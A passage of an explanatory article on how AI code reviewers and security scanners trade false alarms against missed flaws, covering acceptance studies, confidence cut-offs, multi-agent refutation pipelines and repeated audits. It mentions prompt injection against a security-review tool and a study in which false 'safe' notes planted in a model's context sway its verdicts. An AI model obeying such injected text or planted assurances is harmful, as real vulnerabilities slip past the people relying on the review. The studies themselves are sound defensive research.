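Over-flagging in training can still do harm, because a model under pressure to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which is harder for people to review. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs. For a security team, this means that a reviewer's default setting reflects who has to deal with its false alarms. A program that automatically tests each finding before a person sees it can accept far more false alarms than a busy developer can.

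### What authors' acceptance measures

OpenAI's main evidence from deployment is that authors change the code after 52.7% of comments overall. Google would count the other 47.3% as effective false positives, well above its limit of 10%. Over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but reactions, like Google's button clicks, leave out everyone who ignored the comment.

Other studies have measured the same product in different ways. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers marked AI comments as resolved in popular Python projects. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each suggestion. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on 200 pull requests and compared its comments with 1,505 that experts had verified.

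| Measured by | A comment counts as good if | Share of Codex comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | the author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | a developer marks it as resolved | 54.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | a later developer action addresses it | 66.1% |
| Li and colleagues, *OpenCodeReview* | it matches a comment on the experts' list | 27.8% |

The third figure leaves out pull requests where no person did anything after the review, which were more than half of the total. The fourth counts a correct comment as wrong if the experts' list doesn't include it. The studies also cover different code and different versions of Codex, so none of these numbers can be taken as the reviewer's overall precision.

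Acceptance also depends on more than whether a comment is correct. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a resolved comment was a code change the developer could apply directly. Developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, a much higher share than for Codex, but only 18% of the resolved Copilot comments concerned functional defects, compared with 89% for Codex. Copilot's rate partly reflects easy fixes to documentation and style. Resolution rates also miss some accepted comments. Of 470 unresolved comments that had replies, developers had accepted 114 without marking them resolved.

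Acceptance, like Google's not-useful rate, does not measure how many flaws a reviewer misses. To measure this, the delivery company DoorDash built a test set of 105 past pull requests. Its own reviewer had a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 53.6%, with serious flaws weighted more heavily. A cheaper reviewer that used GPT-5.5 in a single pass had almost the same precision, 84.1%, but a recall of only 30.7%. Developers receiving their comments would have found the two about equally reliable.

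Much of the difference was in minor flaws. The GPT-5.5 reviewer reported 4% of them, and DoorDash's reported 51%. Under OpenAI's formula, a reviewer should leave those out. But the GPT-5.5 reviewer also missed 25 of the 40 critical flaws, while DoorDash's missed 15. DoorDash ran GPT-5.5 in its own setup, so this isn't a test of the Codex product.

### How much AI reviewers miss

The tests of Codex itself also suggest low coverage, though each has problems. In the *OpenCodeReview* comparison, Codex made only 266 comments and found 4.9% of the items on the experts' list. The developers of a competing reviewer ran that test, and the list averages more than seven comments per pull request, probably including many that a reviewer built to find serious bugs would deliberately leave out. In *CodeReviewBench*, Codex came fifth of 15 tools on precision but outside the top five on recall, which puts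 its recall at no more than 46%. To calculate recall, the benchmark takes the issues that developers fixed after the review and measures the share that the tool had flagged, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't count. Two of the benchmark's authors work for companies whose tools it covers.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) avoided that gap by starting from bugs that developers later found and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked AI reviewers to examine that pull request. The best of them, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the 174 known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although language-model judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. GPT-5.2 did better on the most severe bugs, finding 46% of them.

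Low recall matters most when the reviewer makes no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in her talk that people were already beginning to do so. OpenAI recommends using the reviewer alongside human review, not as a replacement. The company has also seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. This is better evidence about misses than acceptance is, but OpenAI gives no figure or comparison group.

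*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how reliable a clean review is. The researchers had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes written by AI agents for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, extra effort reduced misses and left false alarms unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI tested only bugs that a reviewer had already caught once, so even a small budget was enough to find many of them.

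If one in six incoming changes is wrong, a change that Opus approves at medium effort has about a one in eleven chance of being wrong. The stricter tests may overstate the number of misses, because the original request may not have required the behaviour missing from 32 of the 55 wrong changes.

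## Scanners that drop findings by score or by a second AI opinion

When an AI reviewer reports few findings, it may have missed the other flaws, or it may have found them and discarded them. Many scanners collect a long list of candidate findings and then drop some automatically. They may give each finding a confidence score and drop those below a cut-off, or they may have a second model, or the same model in a new session, try to refute each finding.

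In one example, an AI agent written in Python can call a function that inserts a given image file name into a system command. The function checks that the name is text, but not what the text contains, so anyone who can influence the agent's output could add a second command to the name. This is a real flaw, but whether a person sees it depends on the scanner's filter.

### Agent Audit's four tiers

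*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source static analyser for software built around language-model agents. The analyser gives each finding a score between 0 and 1 and uses that score to place it in one of four tiers.

| Score | Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | Block | needs immediate action |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | Warn | probable issue |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Inform | for information |
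| below 0.30 | Suppress | likely false alarm |

More than 20 mechanisms adjust the score according to context. A finding starts at 0.90 if it is in a function that the agent can call as a tool, and at 0.55 if it is in an ordinary function. The analyser multiplies the score by 0.20 if it detects that the code makes the input safe. It also lowers the score for passwords and keys in test files or examples.

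The image function starts at 0.90, which is a warning. But Agent Audit counts Python's `isinstance()` as a safeguard, along with `shlex.quote()`, which makes text safe to use in a command. `isinstance()` only checks the input's type. The function's type check therefore gives no protection but still cuts the score to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and unless another rule raises the score, the tool suppresses a real flaw.

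On synthetic test cases, Agent Audit found every vulnerability, and one in 67 of its findings was false (100% recall, 98.51% precision). Synthetic cases tend to be cleaner than real code, and a tool's rules may fit them unusually well. The team also built a benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities, with some samples from published cases and some based on production code. The tool found 40 of the 42 and raised 6 false alarms (95.24% recall, 86.96% precision). The share of findings that were false was almost nine times as high as on the synthetic cases. Because the benchmark has only 42 vulnerabilities, the true recall on similar code could be as low as about 84%.

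Zhang, Nian and Zhao set the thresholds by experiment and don't report precision for each tier, so a score of 0.92 doesn't necessarily mean a 92% chance that the finding is real. Tool functions also start with a higher score partly because they are riskier, so the score combines how likely a finding is to be real with how dangerous it would be. The two-threshold rule keeps these separate.

### The cut-off in Anthropic's security-review action

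Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* is an open-source add-on for GitHub that has Claude review pull requests and comment on security flaws. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, offers the same analysis through a command whose instructions are in *security-review.md*. These combine a score with a second opinion:

1. Claude looks for vulnerabilities in the change and flags only those it is more than 80% confident someone could exploit.
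2. For each one, a separate sub-task reads the code again, applies a list of exclusions and gives a confidence score from 1 to 10.
3. Claude drops every finding that scores below 8.

The image function would probably pass the first step, since the instructions assign scores of 0.8 to 0.9 to clear patterns with known methods of attack. The developer would then see it if the sub-task gave it an 8 but not if it gave it a 7, even though the instructions define scores from 7 to 10 as "High confidence, likely true vulnerability".

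The instructions also give the reason for being so strict: "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives." This assumes that a false alarm does a lot of harm, as OpenAI's formula for when to comment shows. If checking a comment takes half an hour, an 80% cut-off makes sense for a bug that would lose someone 10 hours only if each false alarm does as much harm as losing 37.5 hours. For a vulnerability that would lose them 500 hours, the figure is about 2,000 hours.

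The exclusions apply however confident Claude is. Some cover problems left to another process, such as outdated third-party libraries. Others drop whole classes of flaw, including denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable. A few rest on assumptions that can be wrong. For example, the list excludes memory-safety flaws in the Rust programming language as impossible, but they can occur in Rust code marked `unsafe`. The list also excludes reports about user-controlled text in an AI's system prompt, although Agent Audit has rules to detect it. Agent Audit could therefore report a line of code that the list excludes, even when there is no disagreement about what the code does.

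Users can customise these rules, as Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* explains. Customisation matters most for a team whose main worry is on the exclusion list, such as one that must keep a service online. That team might not notice the gap, because Claude's final reply contains only the findings that were kept. The documentation gives no figures for precision or recall. It warns that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection, in which text in the code under review manipulates the model, and advises using it only on trusted pull requests.

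Anthropic's later product, Claude Security, also examines each finding independently before an analyst sees it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), users can record their reasons when they dismiss a finding. A later reviewer can then check why a finding was dismissed, at least when a person dismissed it.

### Whether stated confidence is calibrated

An 80% cut-off works as intended only if the ratings are calibrated. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it is indirect. Siddiq and colleagues found widespread overconfidence, but in models rating their own generated code. *ObliVul* (2026) reports better results for a specialised detector that gives each function a probability of being vulnerable. The detector's raw scores generally matched the actual share of vulnerable functions, and recalibration changed them only slightly. A general-purpose model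 that writes "85% confident" in its answer may not do as well as a detector that outputs numerical scores.

Good calibration may not last, either. In *X-LocVul* (2026), a threshold chosen on code from one period could become unusable in a later one, even though the detector still ranked functions better than chance. A scanner with one fixed cut-off for every project and year can't adjust to such changes. The paper recommends that teams record when and on what data they set a threshold, and recalibrate when monitoring shows that conditions have changed.

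A score can also be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of flaw. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right, but makes all its errors by confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake. Security tools could easily have a similar problem. The agent that Xiong and Zhang tested judged 78% of real flaws correctly, so assigning 78% confidence to each would have looked well calibrated, even though most of its mistakes were in a few classes such as weak hashing. Teams therefore need to check calibration separately for each class of flaw.

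How a tool calculates its score also affects what it drops. *RuleForge*, a system that writes rules for detecting web attacks, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet give each rule one probability for sensitivity and one for specificity, then multiplies them. A rule that gets 0.85 on both ends up with about 0.72, so a cut-off of 0.8 on the product would reject it even though both probabilities are above 0.8. *RuleForge* (2026) describes the agreement between the model's reasoning and that of human reviewers as promising, but calls for a larger test. Rules that pass the automated stages still go to a human reviewer.

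### Asking a model to check findings again

The simplest second opinion comes from the same model in a new session. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) with 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each combination scanned about 150 files of a production codebase twice, then judged its own findings again. For this second look, they prompted the model to construct a concrete attack and treat a finding as probably false if it couldn't.

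Galea Curmi and Wilde then audited the 1,232 reports that 12 of the 24 combinations had explicitly rejected over their two runs. These reports went through the same later checks as the others, including a review by a model from another family and, for new findings, a working proof of concept. The checks found that 680 of the rejected reports (55%) were real and had been wrongly rejected, while 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain.

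The loss was smaller than this suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another report of the same flaw. With duplicates within each run removed, the 12 models kept 3,979 real defects and lost 455, or about 10%. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and a defect found in several runs is counted once for each run. If each report takes half an hour to check, the rejections saved about 616 hours. That is less than an hour and a half for each real defect lost, which is too little to justify missing anything more serious than a minor bug.

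GPT-5.6 Sol lost fewer than 2% of the real defects it had found, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about 23%. Grok 4.6 rejected only nine reports, but all nine described real defects. The system dropped another 118 reports only because it had no recorded verdict for them. A rule like the one in *QASecClaw* for failed calls would have kept them.

A model from another family may make different mistakes. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used a Qwen3 model to check the findings of DeepSeek models. The check cut false alarms from 119 to 78 on 130 clean samples without dropping a real flaw. But false alarms remained on 60% of the clean samples, so the check may have dropped no real flaws partly because it rejected so few findings.

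*ABSENTIA* (2026) reports similar gains for a scanner that looks for missing access checks in web applications. A step that tried to refute each finding removed a third of the reports and raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%, while recall changed by only one flaw out of 30. However, the precision figures are based on a model's decisions, and a security reviewer checked 100 of them, too few to confirm the gain.

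*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports a test of a similar filter on a public practice target, with the design fixed beforehand. Removing the filter lowered precision and made no statistically significant difference to recall. The filter kept an estimated 93.8% of real findings, but the true figure could have been as low as 87.5%, below the 90% minimum set in advance. This small test therefore could not rule out that the filter drops one real finding in eight.

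### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, goes further and makes several agents attack each candidate. Before the attacks begin, at least three "hunter" agents search different parts of a codebase for candidates, and each has to explain why its candidates might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

- **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway them. The candidate survives if neither finds a refutation based on the code and the first agent has a plausible attack.
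- **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the flaw and three against. Some see everything so far and others only the claim, and one of the attackers is a stronger model.
- **Stage C.** Agents run a test to see whether the flaw exists, then challenge its severity rating. They lowered the rating in 8 of the 9 cases that Agarwal measured. A candidate with strong arguments but no successful test can move on provisionally, with a flag.
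- **Stage D.** A model from a different family reviews a short summary. If it refutes only part of the claim, the candidate goes back to an earlier stage.

Finally, a person reviews the remaining findings before reporting them. For the image function, an attacker in Stage A might carelessly dismiss the claim because of the type check, and the finding would be dropped. If the finding reached Stage C, an agent could test it by putting a harmless second command in a file name and checking whether it ran.

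Working alone, Agarwal used versions of this method on seven targets over 31 days and spent about $250, not counting his own time. With it, he found four vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers (identifiers in the public catalogue of known flaws), and maintainers accepted eight other security-related fixes. He also found errors in the C++ language standard and in compilers. But he chose the targets, directed the search and rewrote the method as he went, and he says the agents discovered no vulnerability on their own.

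The pipeline rejected about 135 of 171 security candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimated afterwards that Stage A had rejected about 63% of candidates and Stage B about 42% of those left. These estimates are rough, because they account for nearly all the rejections, yet Stage D alone rejected about five. Some campaigns added candidates partway through, which explains part of the mismatch. On the two targets where Agarwal used the settled method, the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

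A rejection rate measures how strict a filter is, and rejecting 79% of the candidates at random would give the same figure. How well the filter works depends on how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real flaws. Agarwal didn't measure recall, and only one is known to have been real.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Before Agarwal required a test, more than 80 agents working on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, endorsed a vulnerability that didn't exist. Ten of them, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, were assigned to review it, and all ten confirmed it.

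The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which a program reacts differently to well-formed and malformed encrypted messages. An attacker who can see the difference can gradually work out a secret. Here, a forged message with valid padding gives the program a wrong key, which fails the next check just as a malformed message does, so the attacker sees no difference. The agents had wrongly assumed that the program would get the real key. Another agent, starting without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, confirming that there was no padding oracle.

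Ten endorsements look convincing because people tend to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose one candidate in five is real, and each reviewer endorses 90% of real candidates and 30% of false ones. A single endorsement raises the probability that a candidate is real from 20% to 43%. Ten endorsements would make it almost certain that the candidate is real if the reviewers' errors were independent. If all ten reviewers make the same errors, the probability stays at 43%.

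Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, since they learned from the same data. Different models are not fully independent either. Agarwal cites research in which models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and agreed more as they became more capable.

Unanimous rejections can be wrong for the same reason. The agents all rejected a possible arithmetic overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to take a file of at least 174 MB, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them. An agent assigned instead to search for other combinations of dimensions then found a trigger of only 4.8 KB, and the flaw became one of the four with CVE numbers.

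These are individual cases, and Agarwal doesn't report how often unanimous agents were right, so we can't tell how much weight agreement deserves. But the cases show why another vote from a similar model is a poor substitute for a test. Scanners that rely on proof by execution, such as those built for the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, routinely run such tests. Tests can also mislead, as in another campaign where a proof of concept detected its own calculation instead of the leak it was meant to find.

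### How models respond to false assurances

Models may also be more willing to accept that code is safe than that it is dangerous. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, usually with notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a necessary check was present or false alarms that it was missing.

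In the main comparison, deepseek-chat correctly identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Of seven models tested later, four had drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

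The answers suggest that the models often didn't check the assurances. During an ordinary audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at first, but the gain fell to about 7 points on new functions and was no longer significant. Checking each claim in a separate call and showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained only 6 points, which could have been chance.

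The size of the effect varied a lot. Models that called nearly every function vulnerable had little room to be misled by a false alarm, and false assurances often had little effect on them. The models also saw each function without the rest of its program. But in six of the seven later models, false assurances swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. If a scanner passes one program's conclusions to another, and an early stage wrongly notes that the image function's input is safe, a later model may accept the note instead of reading the check.

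### Why wrong dismissals are harder to correct

If a filter lets a false alarm through, the next filter, a person or a maintainer can still catch it, but usually nothing rechecks a real flaw that a filter has dropped. Adding filters can therefore remove more false alarms, but it also increases the risk of losing real flaws.

In the earlier example, the loose setting produced 575 findings, of which 80 were real. Suppose they pass through three filters with independent errors, each of which keeps 90% of the real findings and removes 60% of the false ones. About 58 real findings and 32 false ones reach a person. Precision rises from 14% to 65%, but the filters drop about 22 real flaws. At the earlier prices, they save about $29,000 in checks and lose about $130,000 in missed flaws.

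One response is to require more evidence for a dismissal. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on alerts about possible attacks on computer systems, includes instructions for a model that makes the final decision. They warn that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps without human review, while a "true positive" verdict sends it to an analyst. To dismiss an alert, the model needs evidence that the activity was harmless or that the alert itself contains no sign of an attack, and failing to find other suspicious events is not enough.

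Code scanners often reverse this burden of proof and keep a finding only when there is a clear attack. A scanner could instead drop a finding only when the filter can name the safeguard that stops the attack and a separate check confirms that the safeguard works. The image function would meet the first condition, because a model could name the type check, but not the second. For unanimous rejections, Agarwal suggests adding an agent to argue that the flaw is real, though he hasn't tested this. Checking a random sample of the dropped findings by hand would also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws were dropped.

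## The CrossAudit experiments on repeated reading

Repeated checking can add findings as well as remove them. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so an operator can run the same audit several times and keep whatever any run reports. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code and told it to look for use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, 2025). Willison, whose software Heelan used, reports that o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 identical runs. With more code to read, it found a previously unknown flaw in 1 run of 100.

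If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding a known flaw, eight runs have a 49% chance of finding it at least once. But each run can also add false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both effects for an AI auditing system called CrossAudit.

### How CrossAudit works and how Dong tested it

In CrossAudit, one model writes files and an auditor model from another vendor reads them. Before the auditor starts, ordinary code runs deterministic checks, which always give the same result on the same files. One of the default checks confirms that every file listed as an input exists. A stricter profile for scientific work also checks that each number in a report matches the source cited for it.

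The auditor grades each finding as a blocker or as advisory, and code then determines the verdict. A failed check blocks the work, whatever the auditor reports. If the auditor raises a blocker that no check supports, a project setting determines whether the objection blocks the work or goes to a person. This is the choice between reporting and escalating in the two-threshold rule, except that the same setting applies to every unsupported objection, however likely each is to be right. Blocked work goes back to the first model, which by default gets three rounds of revision.

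To test the auditor alone, Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Each problem had visible tests, which both Haiku and the auditor could read, and hidden tests, which neither could. Dong excluded the 60 programs that failed the visible tests. Of the rest, 110 failed the hidden tests and counted as defective, while 910 passed and counted as correct. Dong drew 150 of the correct programs at random. The standard auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times, starting afresh each time. A program counted as flagged if the auditor reported at least one blocker.

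The hidden tests determine which programs are defective without relying on a model's judgement, but the task differs considerably from a security audit. The median problem has a 41-word description and a six-line reference solution, and the defects are ordinary errors, not vulnerabilities. The defective programs had all passed the visible tests, so recall is the share of the harder bugs that the auditor catches. Dong is the sole author and fixed the hypotheses of nearly every study in advance. An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and analysed the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated any of the material.

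### Why false alarms accumulate with repeated reading

Union recall at K readings is the share of defective programs that at least one of the K readings flags. The union false-positive rate is the share of correct programs that at least one of them flags. Neither can fall as K grows, because a later reading that finds nothing doesn't cancel an earlier flag.

Increasing the number of readings from one to eight raised recall from 10.7% to 30.0% and the false-positive rate from about 4.5% to 16.0%. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of flagging any defective program, eight readings would have flagged 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸, or about 60%, of the defective programs. The real figure was half that because the readings kept flagging many of the same programs. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points to recall, so further readings would probably have found more defective programs.

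In the full set of 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, reading each program eight times instead of once would find about 21 more defects and flag about 105 more correct programs. A reviewer would have to check about six flagged programs for each extra defect, which would take three hours at half an hour per check. At the prices given earlier, this would be well worth the time for a vulnerability that costs $6,000, but not for a bug that costs $100.

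An obvious way to cut the false alarms is to keep only findings that recur. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Five Claude configurations each scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of the security company Snyk's own static analyser, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 did, and 80 appeared just once.

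However, the study comes from Snyk and uses Snyk's own analyser as the reference, so a finding that the analyser did not report may still be real. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a probably real SQL injection (a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query) that the analyser had missed. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection in a function that only logged the query and never ran it. Recurrence is weak evidence that a finding is real, for the same reason that agreement among models is weak evidence, as when 80 agents endorsed Agarwal's non-existent OpenSSL flaw.

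Requiring two flags would also have reduced CrossAudit's recall from 30.0% to 14.5%, because 17 of the 33 defects that the eight readings found were flagged only once.

### Adding other models

Dong also pooled 20 readings from three models: eight from GPT-5.6 Terra, eight from Claude Haiku 4.5 and four from GPT-6 Astra. Together they flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Compared with Terra's eight readings alone, the pool would find about 20 more defects in the full set and flag about 182 more correct programs. Pooling would therefore require about ten checks per extra defect, more than rereading with Terra did.

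The pool amounted to fewer than 20 separate looks at each program. CrossAudit ran Haiku at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time. Rereading helps only if the verdict can change, and Haiku's recall rose by only 1.8 points between its first reading and its eighth.

Different models do seem to find different real vulnerabilities. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws in the production codebase they scanned. The most productive of their 24 combinations of model and software found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model.

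A second model can also help because it is a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

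### How instructions and decision rules change the result

In Dong's experiments, changing the auditor's instructions or the rule for what counts as a flag could affect its recall and false-positive rate as much as adding readings.

| Auditor and setting | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
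| GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding counts | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only, one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Three models pooled, blockers only | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blockers only | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding counts | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, blockers only | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |

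The added instruction was to find what the visible tests don't cover. With it, Terra flagged about as many correct programs as the three-model pool but found more of the defects, in fewer than half as many readings. A team that wants more coverage might try rewriting the instructions before paying for more models. Flagged programs still have to be fixed, and in a separate experiment the first model revised its work once after the audit. The share of programs passing the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the added instruction, but the difference could have been chance.

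Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks almost useless if only blockers count, because it reported problems in many programs but graded few of them as blockers. If every finding counts, it looks much better than Terra, but it also flagged about 1.8 times as many correct programs, so its high recall doesn't make it the better auditor. Unlike Terra, Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which limited how much it could gain from rereading. Dong never compared two auditors at the same false-positive rate, which would be the fairest test.

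A team might instead put the costs of errors in the prompt and let the model choose the threshold. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four AI reviewers and 720 code changes, half of which failed their tests. One version of the prompt gave both kinds of error the same cost. The other made approving a bad change ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, so the reviewer should have rejected any change with at least a 9.1% chance of failing. The code and evidence were the same in both versions, so the costs should not have affected the estimated chance of failure.

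When the costs in the prompt changed, the reviewers' estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary variation, since estimates also moved when the prompt stayed the same. For three of the four reviewers, though, the new costs had a clear extra effect. With the 10:1 costs in the prompt, all four made worse decisions than rejecting every change would have. When code applied the same 10:1 rule to estimates from the equal-cost prompt, losses fell for all four, but the rule approved almost nothing. These results support asking the model only for a probability and applying the two thresholds in code.

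The auditor's results also depend on how the prompt describes the task. Dong had the auditor read programs written for single steps of larger scientific problems, 81 of them defective and 150 correct. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. Some of its objections were that a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem. When a revised prompt named the step as the task, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

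With the revised prompt, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The next seven readings raised recall by 11 percentage points and the false positive rate by 16. On the short Python problems, they had raised recall by 19 points and the false positive rate by less than 12, so a team can't assume that the trade-off will be as good on its own code.

### Defects that the description doesn't settle

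The 20 pooled readings left 57 of the 110 defective Python programs unflagged. Two AI raters judged that, for 44 of these, the problem description didn't determine the answer the hidden tests expected. If a description doesn't state what a function should return for an empty list, for example, an auditor has no firm basis for calling the program's answer wrong. Measured recall therefore depends partly on how well the benchmark's descriptions match its tests.

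The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Dong adopted it after seeing the results, and an earlier classification had attributed 46 of the 57 to inputs that the visible tests didn't try. One of the raters was the agent that ran the studies. Ambiguity also didn't always prevent detection. Across six model families and 40 readings, 43 of the 68 defects that both raters considered ambiguous were flagged at least once.

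Dong also tried adding a missing rule to the descriptions of 32 ambiguous cases. The auditor then correctly diagnosed nine defects, up from none with the original descriptions. A model had written the rules without seeing the expected answers, and 23 of them contradicted the hidden tests. All nine correct diagnoses were in cases whose rules did not contradict the tests, but they came from only five problems, so this result could also be due to chance.

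The auditor can flag a defective program without finding the defect. In one reading for which Dong kept the full text, the auditor reported a problem in 9 defective programs but described the actual fault in only 5 to 7. Some false positives may also be partly right. When Dong repeated the eight readings of the correct programs, the auditor flagged 20 programs. Two of these gave a different answer from the reference solution on an input that wasn't in the hidden tests.

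### What deterministic checks catch and what models catch

To compare the deterministic checks with the auditor, Dong took 74 correct scientific programs and packaged each with its inputs, a log of its run, a results file and a short report. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log did not all agree. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number, as they might if someone had carefully fabricated a result.

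The checks only compare one file with another, so they caught all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 consistent fabrications. With four readings, the auditor flagged 23 of the fabrications, and 21 of those flags rested on a sound argument. In one case, it worked out from the code that a result should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. The checks raised no false alarms on the 74 original packages, while the auditor flagged 12. Eight of those 12 flags correctly identified mistakes in how Dong's study built the packages.

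But the fabrications could be detected without a model. Rerunning the programs and comparing their output with the report exposed 70 of the 74 faults of both kinds. The other four involved outputs so close to zero that the comparison treated the difference as rounding. The equivalent check in security is running a proof of concept.

Rules written from each data table's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables and flagged none of the 140 clean ones. The auditor caught 65 faulty tables and flagged 4 clean ones. Together, the two methods caught 112. The auditor noticed some mixed units and swapped columns that the rules missed, but it caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a simple rule finds every time.

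### CREED and the number of findings a person must read

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) measure "overhead", the number of findings a person must read for each known vulnerability found. They use it because one flagged program can have many findings, so a false-positive rate doesn't directly measure how much work an auditor will create for a team. They count a vulnerability as found only if a finding explains its cause.

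The CREED tool prompts a model to list what a function does, infer what its developer assumed, and look for conditions in which those assumptions fail. One sign-in function gave the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that attackers couldn't learn which accounts existed. But it ran the slow password hash only for real users, and CREED found that an attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the response.

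Liu and Böhme tested CREED with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions containing recently disclosed vulnerabilities. CREED found 39 of the vulnerabilities (78%) and produced 310 findings. The next best method, a general prompt with the model's reasoning mode switched on, found 34 and produced 384 findings. The table shows CREED's results if a person reads only the first few findings for each function. The last column shows about how many more findings the person would have to read to catch each additional vulnerability.

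| Findings read per function | Known vulnerabilities found | Findings read per vulnerability | Extra findings per extra vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 23 (46%) | 2.2 | n/a |
| First two | 34 (68%) | 2.9 | 4 |
| First three | 36 (72%) | 4.1 | 25 |
| All | 39 (78%) | 7.9 | 54 |

If each check costs $60, finding each of the last three vulnerabilities costs about $3,200, which is still worthwhile if missing one costs $6,000. The true cost may be lower, because overhead counts every finding that doesn't match the known vulnerability as false. When Liu and Böhme examined the first finding for each function, 37 of the 50 were real, including 14 vulnerabilities they hadn't been looking for.

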